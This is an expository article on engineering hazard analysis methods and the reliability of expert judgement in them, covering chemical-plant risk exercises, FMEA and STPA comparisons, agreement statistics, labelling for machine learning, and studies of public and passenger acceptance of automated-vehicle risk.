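Process engineers often use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team takes one section of the plant at a time and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature. For "more temperature" in a pressure vessel, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would stop it. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) used a version of HAZOP for computer systems, along with a second method, to study a robot that holds up patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing or a misread situation rather than a broken part. They caution that the guide words work only if the analysts apply them creatively.

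Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. Analysts list how each part could fail and what would happen, then score the severity, the likelihood and the difficulty of detecting the failure, commonly from 1 to 10. They multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. An analyst who scores a failure 8, 3 and 5 gets 120, while a colleague who makes each score one point higher gets 9 × 4 × 6 = 216, so small differences of opinion can move a failure a long way up the list. Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from an accident down to the combinations of events that could cause it.

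Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) describes its four steps. First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Second, they draw a diagram of who or what controls what. Third, they ask whether each command would be dangerous if given, withheld, given too early or late, stopped too soon or continued too long. Fourth, they work out how each dangerous case could come about. For example, an insulin pump might deliver exactly the dose its software calculated, just after the patient had injected insulin by hand. STPA should find this case, which a list of component failures could miss because no part has failed.

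Hazard analysis of learned components needs to cover training as well as operation, because the cause of a failure may lie in the training data or the training process. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers and found that most considered only the system in operation.

Carmakers rate hazards using the hazard analysis and risk assessment procedure in ISO 26262. Experts rate severity from 1 to 3, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous) from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means that people could hardly avoid the harm. Each scale also has a zero for negligible cases. A table converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), and its results match those from adding the ratings. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower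 totals require only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a car might brake hard for no reason on a motorway. One expert rates this hazard 3, 4 and 3, which gives level D. Another rates it one point lower on every scale, which gives level A. For level D, the standard highly recommends testing the software by injecting faults, but for level A it only recommends this.

Many industries also use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. A hazard's position on the grid shows how urgently someone must deal with it. The scales often use words such as "likely" and "catastrophic", and experts who interpret those words differently place the same hazard in different squares.

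### One ammonia store, many answers

The largest tests of agreement come from the chemical industry. Between 1988 and 1990, 11 teams from several EU countries analysed the same plant, an ammonia store with undersea and underground pipelines, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which coordinated the work. Amendola, Contini and Ziomas published results in 1992. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) recall in *ASSURANCE* that the teams' final results differed greatly and that the sources of the differences could not be analysed in enough detail. The organisers had hoped to separate the effects of team and method. According to an entry in the EU's research project database, CORDIS, the Dutch environment ministry was to repeat another team's analysis with the same software.

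A second exercise, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 to find out where such differences come from. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven experienced teams, one of them from Britain's HSE, analysed another ammonia store. The store had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline and loading points for ships and trucks. The teams visited the site, received the same documents and agreed on some common assumptions.

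Each team first looked for hazards with its own methods. The lists differed considerably in detail, but every team found the most important events. The teams understood terms such as "likely event" and "catastrophic event" differently, and several redefined their categories for each project.

Six teams then estimated how often particular accidents would occur. The table converts some of their highest and lowest estimates into average intervals.

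| Accident | Most pessimistic team | Most optimistic team | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck's loading arm breaks or comes loose | Once in 270 years | Once in 6.7 million years | 25,000 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | Once in 170 years | Once in 240,000 years | 1,400 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | Once in 1 million years | Once in 100 million years | 100 |
| Main feed pipe leaks badly | Once in 4,800 years | Once in 200,000 years | 42 |
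| Pressurised tank ruptures | Once in 77,000 years | Once in 2 million years | 26 |

Some of the differences came from the data. The plant had no long record of its own accidents, so the teams used general failure rates from databases, and sometimes took different numbers from the same database. Other differences came from what each team chose to count. The team with the most pessimistic figure for the truck's loading arm included causes such as excessive movement of the arm, and these causes accounted for most of that figure.

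For the feed pipe, the teams assumed lengths from 10 to 1,000 metres. The team with the shortest length still gave the highest frequency, because it also counted external damage, which outweighed everything else. For another pipe, one team assumed it was in use for only five hours a year, while the other five assumed constant use. That difference alone changes the estimate by a factor of 1,752.

Lauridsen and colleagues call variation "operational" uncertainty when it comes from the analysts' own choices, such as where to draw the boundary of a system or which database to trust. Knowing more about ammonia would not remove it. They also recall an earlier exercise on system reliability in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates, so a reader who saw only one team's report would have been too confident in it.

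The six teams agreed much better on the order of the hazards. Four of them considered the ship's unloading arm the most likely to fail, and all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely accident. The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident would require, instead of estimating frequencies, and its ranking was nearly the reverse. It put the truck's tank among the most likely accidents, because one or two failures would be enough, and the ship's arm among the least likely. Its method ignored how reliable each barrier was, so one very strong barrier counted for less than two weak ones.

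Ranking hazards is enough to decide which to deal with first, but it does not show whether a vessel meets a target of one burst in 2,000 years, and the required SIL of a protective valve depends on that.

The teams also disagreed about how far the harm would reach. One team estimated that lethal effects would extend 570 metres if one of the pressurised tanks ruptured in unfavourable weather, while another estimated 3,800 metres. A planner keeping housing out of that zone would have to restrict about 44 times as much land under the second estimate. Estimates for the rupture of a ship's tank ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, largely because specialists had not settled how liquid ammonia behaves when it spills onto water.

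Scientists can test models of how a gas cloud spreads. HSE (2022), for example, presented an international project that compared such models with measurements from earlier ammonia releases. But no experiment can test an estimate that a tank will rupture once in a million years.

Even disagreement this wide does not always change the verdict. The organisers had invented a dense population around the plant to bring out differences between the teams. For an accident expected once in 100,000 years, the teams' estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000. The limit used for comparison was 10, so every team that made the calculation found the risk too high. If the limit had been 100, the verdict would have depended on which team did the analysis.

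### Do two groups find the same hazards?

In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (2009), Shebl, Franklin and Barber compared two groups of staff in the same hospital trust who used failure mode and effect analysis (FMEA) on the same process, the use of vancomycin and gentamicin. These two antibiotics can harm patients if the dose is wrong. Fewer than a fifth of the failures appeared on both groups' lists, and the groups' scores also differed. The researchers advised hospitals not to rely on FMEA alone.

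A small overlap also suggests that both groups missed a lot. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake from how many of the fish in one catch turn up again in a second. Suppose two groups each find 40 hazards, and 10 are on both lists. The second group has found a quarter of the first group's hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, its 40 are a quarter of the total, so there are about 160, and the combined list has only 70 of them. This estimate assumes that the groups work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice some hazards are obvious and others are very hard to spot, so the true number may well be higher.

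The choice of method also affects what people find. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared three methods by having 21 students at the University of Stuttgart use them to derive safety requirements for software. Three groups of seven students used each method once, on a different system each time (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft's collision warning system).

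| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of all types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA did best on both counts, though it took longest. The students had two hours for each task, so those using STPA may have run out of time. Few had experience of safety analysis, and experts might have done better with the methods they knew.

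Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no complete list of the requirements, so they calculated the shares in the first column by dividing each method's count by the total that all three methods produced. The shares add up to 100 per cent, as they would if the total included duplicates. STPA's 44 per cent therefore does not mean that the students found 44 per cent of the requirements they should have found. A requirement that all three groups overlooked did not lower any group's score.

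The same difficulty affects hazard analysis with language models. Of the 31 papers that Qi and colleagues surveyed, one from 2023 examined using ChatGPT for STPA. A language model can list many hazards in minutes, and some may be ones that a tired team would miss. But if researchers score the list against one written by experts, they measure agreement with those experts, and a genuine hazard that the experts overlooked may count as an error. Running the model ten times also can't replace consulting ten experts, because all ten runs draw on the same training, and a hazard missing from one is likely to be missing from the others.

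### Rules for ratings

Even when experts work from the same list of hazards, they may rate them differently. Khastgir and colleagues blame this partly on ISO 26262, which gives sample tables for severity, exposure and controllability but no objective procedure for choosing a rating. Experts therefore rely on their own experience and assumptions, and the same expert may judge differently on another day. Companies also have a reason to prefer the lower of two plausible ratings, because a higher ASIL makes development more expensive.

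A second team could repeat the analysis and check the first team's work for bias, but Khastgir and colleagues consider this too slow and costly for carmakers. Instead, they wrote explicit rules for rating severity and controllability and tested them in a workshop with functional safety experts from several countries. The researchers left out exposure because they expected all the experts to rate it the same in the chosen scenario. The experts' ratings varied less when they used the rules, which the researchers revised after seeing the results.

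The improvement held only where the rules were complete and well explained. Elsewhere, experts had to interpret them, and the variation returned. Complete rules are hard to write. A rule that bases severity on collision speed, for example, would also have to cover the direction of impact, the passengers' ages and whether the other party is on a bicycle.

Rules can also make experts agree on a wrong answer. If a rule states that any driver can control a sudden loss of steering assistance below 30 km/h, everyone who follows it will give the same rating, even if older drivers cannot turn the wheel. Khastgir and colleagues cite a review of quantitative risk analysis that makes the same point about prescribing a single method, which would bring the results closer together without ensuring they were accurate.

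### What kappa measures

Researchers often report agreement as a percentage, but two people can agree often by chance, especially when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two engineers each sort the same 100 hazards and each call 10 of them serious. If they chose at random, both would say "serious" 1 per cent of the time and "not serious" 81 per cent of the time, so they would agree on 82 hazards. If they agree on 90 instead, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Although the engineers agree on 90 per cent of all the hazards, they agree on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them considers serious.

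Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026) reported much higher agreement in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*. Two analysts independently read 59 reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants. They used a coding manual to decide whether each event involved a problem with a procedure, a problem with the displays and controls, or a combination in which the display or control problem led to the procedure problem. Their kappas were 0.89 for procedures, 0.82 for displays and controls, and 0.85 for the combination.

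The final count included 22 events attributed to displays and controls. If both analysts used that label about that often, chance agreement would be 53 per cent, and a kappa of 0.82 would mean they agreed on about 54 of the 59 reports.

The coders disagreed in some respect on eight reports and resolved the differences by discussing the evidence. Some reports mentioned a confusing display without identifying it as a cause. In others it was unclear whether the procedure was inadequate or the operator had not followed it. Under the manual, a confusing display counted only if there was explicit evidence that it had influenced what the operator saw or did. That rule is reasonable, but a manual with a lower threshold could have produced equally good agreement on more events.

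Coding past events is much easier than foreseeing new ones. The analysts answered three yes-or-no questions about each of a fixed set of reports, which already contained the investigators' findings on the causes and what the plant had done about them. When the analysts sorted the display problems into types, they could also use the repair as a clue. A newly installed physical barrier, for example, suggested a problem with the layout. An expert who analyses a new control room has to think of an event before rating it, with no investigation or repair to draw on.

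The high kappas are also evidence of accurate coding only if the investigators were right. If an investigator blamed an operator and did not mention a misleading display, both analysts would probably have coded the event in the same wrong way.

### Labels as a substitute for the truth

Developers of machine-learned components also depend on experts' agreement, because they train and test these components on examples that people have labelled. A program that looks for eye disease learns from photographs of the retina that doctors have graded, and its makers test it on other photographs, treating doctors' grades as ground truth.

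Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina. Doctors grade the damage from images, on a scale from none to severe, and they often disagree. Early signs include microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessels that look like red dots and are easy to miss or to mistake for dirt on the lens. Researchers usually measure agreement on such a scale with a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement of three grades as worse than a disagreement of one.

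Developers can combine several opinions into one reference standard by taking a vote. If three doctors are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6 per cent of cases. But voting reduces accuracy when most doctors are likely to make the same mistake. If each doctor has only a 40 per cent chance of noticing a faint microaneurysm, the chance that at least two of the three notice it is 35 per cent, so a majority vote would miss it more often than a single doctor would.

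Alternatively, a panel can discuss the images on which its members disagree until they reach a consensus. In 2018 Krause and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Three retinal specialists graded photographs separately and then discussed their disagreements. The majority vote and the consensus differed most often because the majority had missed microaneurysms. In a discussion, the one doctor who has seen a microaneurysm can point it out to the others. But a confident or senior doctor can also talk colleagues out of a correct answer, and a panel normally has no reason to discuss an image that all its members have misread in the same way.

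Errors in the reference standard distort testing as well as training. If a panel has mislabelled 5 per cent of the test images, a program that is always right will score 95 per cent. A program that has learned to copy the panel's mistakes could score 100 per cent, so a developer who went by the scores would choose the worse program.

Sometimes developers can use a reference that doesn't depend on opinion. Pathologists can examine tissue from a suspicious lump, and the maker of a glucose sensor can compare its readings with laboratory measurements. These checks have their own errors. Doctors also don't normally take tissue from a patient whose scan looks healthy, so disease that everyone reading the scan missed goes undetected until it causes symptoms, if it ever does.

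Some disagreements about labels have no correct answer. Labellers of road scenes might differ over whether a man sitting on a parked motorcycle is a pedestrian or a rider. The developer has to choose a definition, preferably based on how the car should respond to the man.

### Using human vision as the requirement

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues proposed a way to write requirements for machine vision without first defining what a pedestrian or a dog looks like. Their principle is that a change to an image should not affect the machine's decisions if it doesn't affect people's.

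To make this testable, Hu and colleagues altered ordinary photographs in eight ways, such as blurring them or changing the brightness, and measured how visible each change was. Experiments with about 2,000 people then measured how much change they could tolerate before they recognised objects less reliably. The software had to perform as well within that range as it did on the original photographs. Hu and colleagues tested 13 existing image classifiers and found weaknesses that other methods had not detected.

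They wrote two kinds of requirement. The first requires the software to be as accurate on the altered images as on the originals, which testers can check only if they have correct labels. The second requires it to give the same answer before and after the change. A developer can check this on millions of unlabelled photographs, but software that calls a cyclist a lamp post in both versions will pass.

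The method replaces a panel's opinion with a measured limit, but engineers still have to choose which changes to test, which people to recruit and how small a drop in human performance to treat as no drop. The requirement also doesn't cover conditions in which human vision fails, so software could meet it and still miss a pedestrian in fog so thick that most people would miss him too. A manufacturer whose car also has radar might reasonably want the car to do better.

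## What the public accepts and what passengers feel as safe

Standards define tolerable risk in terms of society's current values, so engineers need to find out what those values are. A hazard expert may know how often a storage tank ruptures, but that doesn't tell her how many ruptures the neighbours should tolerate. Since the late 1960s, researchers have tried to find out what risks people accept, some by studying behaviour and others by asking people.

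### Acceptable risk in accident records

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed working out acceptable risk from accident statistics and economic data. He assumed that these data showed a trade-off society had already made between the deaths a technology causes and the benefits it brings. He also assumed that this trade-off would last long enough to guide decisions about new technology.

Otway and Cohen (1975) summarise Starr's results in *Revealed Preferences*. People seemed willing to accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. The acceptable risk also rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make about eight times the risk acceptable. Starr included caveats, but others often left them out and quoted the results almost as laws of behaviour.

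Otway and Cohen fitted curves to Starr's own data and got different powers:

| Data | Power of the benefit, Starr | Power of the benefit, Otway and Cohen |
|---|---|---|
| Miners' wages and accidents | 3 | About 1 |
| Voluntary activities | 3 | 1.8 |
| Involuntary activities | 3 | About 6 |

Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour in basic pay from the miners' wages, because people in perfectly safe jobs also earn a wage. Starr had only four points for involuntary activities: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had no benefit figure for natural hazards and placed that point arbitrarily, so Otway and Cohen left it out and fitted a curve to the other three. Their curves for voluntary and involuntary activities cross, so no single ratio, 1,000 or any other, separates the two.

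The estimates of benefit were as uncertain as the curves. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, based on the national output that would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen used the utility industry's output instead and got at most $100. If acceptable risk really rose with the cube of the benefit, that tenfold difference would change the acceptable risk from electricity by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the gap Starr saw between voluntary and involuntary risks.

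Better data would not remove their main objection, which is that people act on risks as they understand them, and for many other reasons. Americans' use of cars grew about sevenfold while their disposable income, after inflation, grew about fourfold. Many may have started driving because they could afford a car rather than because driving had become safe enough. Larger coal mines paid better than small ones and also had fewer accidents, so miners' pay can't have simply been compensation for danger.

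### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands for their views on 30 activities and technologies, from food colouring to nuclear power. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the exercise with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013.

Each participant first rated the activities on either their risk of death or their benefit to society, giving the lowest one a score of 10 and scoring the others in proportion. All participants then judged whether each activity could be riskier, was acceptable as it stood or was too risky. Anyone who chose "too risky" completed the sentence "To be acceptable, it would have to be ____ times safer."

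Starr's method treats the risks people live with as accepted, but the Oregon group judged the present risk too high in half of its judgements. In 2013, 26 per cent of judgements were that the risk was too high and 66 per cent that it was acceptable. Some of the risks had fallen by then, including deaths from guns and smoking, and the Oregon group was unusually concerned about the environment. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the fall in risk is the more likely explanation for the difference, though they cannot separate the two.

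The answers for single items are hard to turn into a rule. Handguns had the highest perceived risk of all, 77, yet on average people wanted almost no reduction. Motor vehicles scored 50 for risk, and people wanted them to be 7.9 times safer if they had rated risks first, or 4.7 times safer if they had rated benefits first. (Across all 30 items, the order made no significant difference.)

These figures are geometric means, which reduce the effect of very large answers without removing it. An answer of "acceptable" counts as 1. If half of the group whose mean was 7.9 had found cars acceptable as they are, the other half would have needed to ask for a factor of about 62 on average. A mean such as 7.9 may therefore be far from nearly everyone's answer.

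Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people agreed more about how dangerous things are than about how much danger to allow. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (everybody ranks the items in the same order). Agreement was 0.50 for benefits and 0.37 for risks, but only 0.21 and 0.28, in the two groups, for how much safer each item should be. But in the more uniform Oregon group, agreement was 0.50 for both risks and the desired reduction in risk.

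Starr's idea that people tolerate more risk in return for more benefit got weak support in 1978, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42. In 2013 there was no significant correlation.

The two groups perceived risk in a similar pattern. People feel more at risk from things that they dread, cannot control and associate with many deaths at once, and from things that seem new and poorly understood. Dread mattered more in 2013 than in 1978. People might therefore demand more safety from an automated car, in which they give up control, although giving up control doesn't rule out acceptance, at least for an industry with a long safety record. The same participants considered commercial aviation dreadful and largely beyond a passenger's control, and still judged that it could acceptably be somewhat riskier than it is.

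The two approaches give different results partly because they measure preferences under different conditions. Someone who says in a survey that cars should be eight times safer may still drive to work every day because there is no bus. Her driving shows what risk she will tolerate given the alternatives, while her survey answer shows what she would like if safety required no sacrifice. A regulator deciding what a manufacturer must spend on safety needs something in between. Cole and Withey (1981) reviewed the psychology and politics of such judgements in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* and doubted that anyone could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold.

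### The British workshops

British law compares automated vehicles with "careful and competent" human drivers instead of setting a numerical threshold. Before the government published its draft safety principles, it paid for research on how the public understands that phrase. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people. Two took place in Leicester, a large city, two in Stirling, a small one, and two were for people from Acle and nearby villages in rural Norfolk. Each area had one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers.

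The participants discussed road safety, watched a video about automated vehicles and questioned an expert. They then worked in groups to sort driving scenarios and kinds of evidence. They filled in a survey before and after the workshop.

Drivers and non-drivers described good driving in terms of behaviour and rarely mentioned crash rates. Both groups wanted a driver who is considerate, follows the rules, anticipates what others will do and communicates with them. Drivers also wanted someone predictable and adaptable. Non-drivers put more weight on attention, a calm temper and knowing what the vehicle can do in the conditions. People in Norfolk also mentioned farm machinery, wildlife and reversing on single-track lanes.

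An engineer could write tests for some of these wishes, such as using indicators or braking in good time, but others, such as "common sense" and "intuition", have no obvious measure. Some of the wishes also conflict. Rural non-drivers wanted automated vehicles to follow the Highway Code with almost no deviation, while rural drivers expected them to cross road markings when necessary and to avoid frustrating other people by being too cautious. A rulebook must rank staying within the centre line above or below making progress, and either ranking would please one of these groups at the expense of the other.

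Many participants thought the "careful and competent" benchmark was reasonable but vaguely worded. One called it "quite woolly", and another complained that 15 people in the room had 15 opinions of what it meant. In one group, one person took it to mean the best 5 per cent of drivers, while another thought half of all drivers qualified. Some rural drivers preferred "safe and competent" because they believed "safe" would be easier to measure, though the rest of this subject gives little reason to expect that.

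People's experience of the roads affected what they accepted as safe. Most drivers believed that the majority of British drivers are careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. When the researchers showed them casualty figures, most people took the figures as support for what they already thought. Those who trusted other drivers thought the number of deaths and serious injuries was small for the amount of driving, while those who didn't thought it was large.

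Support for the benchmark grew when the organisers explained that it is higher than the average driver's standard. They used a graph of driving quality that ran from dangerous driving, through the average, up to careful and competent driving as a "golden standard". The share of those surveyed who called the benchmark reasonable rose from 37.9 per cent before the workshops to 72.6 per cent afterwards. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure, whose share fell from 44.8 to 16.7 per cent, while the share who said the benchmark was not reasonable fell from 17.2 to 10.7 per cent.

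Several other things happened between the surveys besides the explanation, and there was no comparison group that went without it. The Department for Transport says only that the explanation appeared to increase confidence. The explanation also changed what people were being asked to support. The law does not say how far above average a careful and competent driver is. If manufacturers later choose a modest version of the benchmark, they cannot claim the support of people who endorsed a golden standard.

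After hearing the "careful and competent driver" benchmark explained, participants applied it strictly. When shown a road incident, they usually thought such a driver would have avoided it and rarely found enough mitigating circumstances. However, they already knew the outcome, which makes the right action look more obvious than it was at the time. One non-driver in Leicester argued for leniency because a single accident doesn't lead to a ban on all human drivers.

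The workshops cannot show what share of the British public holds any of these views. The participants were not a random sample, and only 11 were rural non-drivers. Even a random sample of 84 people would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on the 72.6% figure. After several hours with an expert, the participants also knew more about automated vehicles than most people do. The researchers recommend a survey of a nationally representative sample. The workshop results are better suited to showing which arguments people find persuasive and where the wording confuses them.

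Participants agreed much more about who should judge the evidence. In the final survey, 35 of the 84 said they would most trust independent certification or audits, and 16 said real-world safety results. Nobody suggested that manufacturers should set the standard, and some said unprompted that companies with money at stake should have no part in it.

### How many times safer?

Surveys that ask people for a number tend to produce stricter benchmarks than the legal one, and the number depends on the question. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether different levels of traffic risk were acceptable, some for human-driven and some for self-driving vehicles. They then compared the levels that equal shares of people accepted, rather than asking people how many times safer self-driving vehicles should be.

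By that comparison, respondents would tolerate self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. But half of the respondents hoped for a traffic risk about 100 times lower than the present one. A regulator could therefore use the same survey to support a target of four times safer or 100 times safer, depending on whether the aim is a risk people will tolerate or one they would be content with.

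If no deaths occur during testing, demonstrating a hundredfold improvement takes 20 to 25 times as much driving as demonstrating a fourfold or fivefold one. A manufacturer might be able to afford a fleet large enough to show that it has met the lower target, but have no practical way to show that it has met the higher one.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) looked for the reasons behind such demands in three studies with 4,566 people. Most people consider themselves better drivers than average, so a car that is slightly safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than their own driving, although for many of them it would be safer. People also trusted an automated driver less than a human one with comparable performance. Both tendencies proved hard to correct.

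A regulator could reasonably give less weight to demands for extra safety from people who overrate their own driving. A pedestrian who wants the car to be safer than the average driver because she gains nothing from it would be harder to dismiss. Surveys that ask only how many times safer than human drivers a car should be don't distinguish between these two groups. They also don't specify whether "human drivers" includes drunk and tired ones, which could change the multiple even if the car stayed the same.

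### What patients will risk for a benefit

Patients choosing a medical device can weigh a risk against a benefit they themselves will receive. Researchers study these choices with discrete-choice experiments, in which participants see pairs of imaginary treatments that differ in effectiveness, side effects and risk of death, and choose one from each pair. The researchers calculate the acceptable risk from the pattern of choices, so participants don't have to name one.

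For a weight-loss device, a simple model might be

value = a × weight lost − b × risk of death − k,

where a and b show how much each matters to the patient and k is the burden of having the operation. Having no device has a value of zero. The maximum acceptable risk is the one that brings the value of the device down to zero:

maximum risk = (a × weight lost − k) / b.

As an invented example, let a be 0.2 for each per cent of body weight lost, b be 1 for each 1-in-10,000 risk of death, and k be 1. A patient would then accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 for a loss of 10 per cent and 2 in 10,000 for a loss of 15 per cent. She would accept no risk for a loss of 5 per cent, because the benefit would only just make up for having the operation.

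Unlike the comparisons between robot runs, these choices give a maximum acceptable risk, because the option of no device sets the zero point and the risks have units. If people choose less consistently, a, b and k all shrink by the same factor, so the maximum acceptable risk stays the same.

The method still depends on people understanding small probabilities. If they react to a risk of 1 in 1,000 almost as they do to 1 in 10,000, the linear formula is wrong, and so is any maximum calculated from it. An average can also mislead. If half of the patients would accept a risk of 3 in 10,000 and the other half would accept none, the average of 1.5 in 10,000 represents neither group.

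The FDA supported an experiment of this kind to help it assess obesity devices. In *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (2015), Ho and colleagues reported the choices of 540 American adults with a body mass index of at least 30, the usual definition of obesity. They used these choices to build a tool that calculates the largest risk of death patients would accept for a given weight loss, or the smallest weight loss that would justify a given risk. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would want to lose about 10 per cent of her body weight and keep it off for five years before accepting a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, while more cautious patients would want more.

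In January 2015 the FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant that sends electrical pulses to a nerve between the brain and the stomach. In the main trial, patients with a working device lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight after a year than patients with an inactive one, short of the trial's target of 10 points. The agency's reasons for approving the device anyway included the survey's finding that some patients would accept its risks for the weight loss they could expect.

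An implant can be safe enough even if only some patients would accept its risk, because the others can refuse it. This reasoning does not apply to a car that overtakes cyclists. The passenger may accept a narrower gap for a quicker journey, but the cyclist bears most of the risk and has not been asked to accept it.

Insulin controllers are more like the implant. A choice experiment could show how much risk of severe low blood sugar a patient would accept for better long-term health. Engineers would still need medical evidence to turn that level of risk into a glucose limit.

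### Measuring how safe a ride feels

People's opinions about automated cars in general may differ from how they feel inside one. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 32 people in a simulator on a moving platform that reproduced the motion of a real car. The simulated car took a bend and braked for a stop sign, in either a calm or a more dynamic style. In half the runs, a pedestrian crossed in front of it.

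Participants turned a knob throughout the ride to rate their comfort from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable), with 5 as neutral. The researchers also recorded their faces, eyes, heart activity and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Each participant experienced every combination twice.

The dynamic driving style caused more discomfort than the calm one. The pedestrian's presence doubled the drop in comfort in the dynamic style but had no significant effect on comfort in the calm style. The car accelerated and braked identically with and without the pedestrian, so the difference must have come from what people saw. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that passengers were reacting to how bad the outcome would be if the car failed to stop. Some passengers said that seeing the car brake in good time for the pedestrian in the calm style increased their trust.

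The researchers had hoped that software could read fear or surprise from the webcam pictures, so that passengers would not have to report their feelings. They tried it on the most uncomfortable combination and could analyse 24 faces. Fifteen showed no detectable expression. Fear was never the dominant expression in the other nine. Eight of them looked happy at some point, usually after the pedestrian had crossed, and four looked surprised.

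The software could have missed some reactions because it has trouble recognising fear, the camera was above eye level and some participants wore large eye-tracking glasses. But the researchers checked the videos themselves and found no visible reactions that it had missed. The participants also knew they were in a simulator, and might look more frightened in a real car. Even so, a developer who relied on a cabin camera could easily mistake a smile of relief for enjoyment.

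Skin conductance was more informative, but only when combined with the car's acceleration. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the knob's position from five seconds of data. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 1 point of the actual position in the middle of the scale, widening to 2 points at the ends. On data set aside for testing, the network was right 62.9 per cent of the time using acceleration alone, 55.5 per cent using skin conductance alone and 65.1 per cent using both. Every participant had felt the same few motions, so the training and test data were very similar, and these scores are weak evidence of how well the network would do on other roads.

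Participants' ratings varied widely in size and timing, even though everyone had the same rides. Expectations also mattered. Before the last four runs, the researchers falsely told participants that the car might now hit the pedestrian. One participant experienced a run as more aggressive and was surprised to learn that it was identical to an earlier one. Another gave ratings that the researchers considered unrealistic, and remarked that it was normal for a car to nudge a pedestrian. The researchers excluded this participant's data as irrelevant to how automated vehicles should behave. The exclusion is defensible, but it meant that they judged what driving is acceptable before they began analysing what people find acceptable.

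The knob also measured comfort, which is not quite the same as feeling safe. Some of the discomfort in the bend may have come just from the sideways force.

### A model fitted to 141,628 ratings

In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) gave up realism for a much larger sample. They showed 2,164 people videos of simulated motorway driving, seen from an automated car. The 105 events included a car ahead braking hard, cars merging or changing lanes in front, and the automated car joining a busy motorway. After each six-second clip, viewers rated its most dangerous moment from 0 to 10.

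One rating per clip does not show how the feeling rose and fell. To reconstruct this, He and colleagues assumed that each scripted action, such as braking or changing lane, sets off a response that rises quickly and fades more slowly. They took the start of each response from the script, its typical shape from a separate simulator study with 25 people, and its size from the ratings. They then compared the reconstructed curves with continuous ratings people had given for nine events, all of which involved a car merging and then braking. The two differed by about 0.29 points on the ten-point scale.

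The curves show why a single rating can mislead. In one clip the automated car followed another closely for the whole six seconds, and in a second clip the car ahead braked suddenly. Felt risk peaked at almost the same level in both, 5.41 and 5.11, but its average over the clip was 5.41 for close following and 2.78 for braking. A limit on the peak would treat these rides as nearly the same, while a limit on the average would allow the braking and might forbid the close following. Engineers who want to limit felt risk therefore have to choose whether to limit it at every step or on average, as they do with anything else they limit.

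He and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the curves from 36 measures of the vehicles' motion. On events not used in training, its typical error was 0.51 points, compared with 1.62 and 2.12 for two models based on simple physics. The network had far more freedom to fit the data than either physics model. The researchers had also reconstructed the curves it was predicting, so its error in predicting what people actually felt must be somewhat uncertain.

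The network gave more weight to closing speed and how hard the car would have to brake while felt risk was rising, and to distance and speed while it was falling. The analysis describes only the network, and passengers may judge risk differently. If they judge it the same way, a car could reassure them once a danger has passed by opening up a clear gap.

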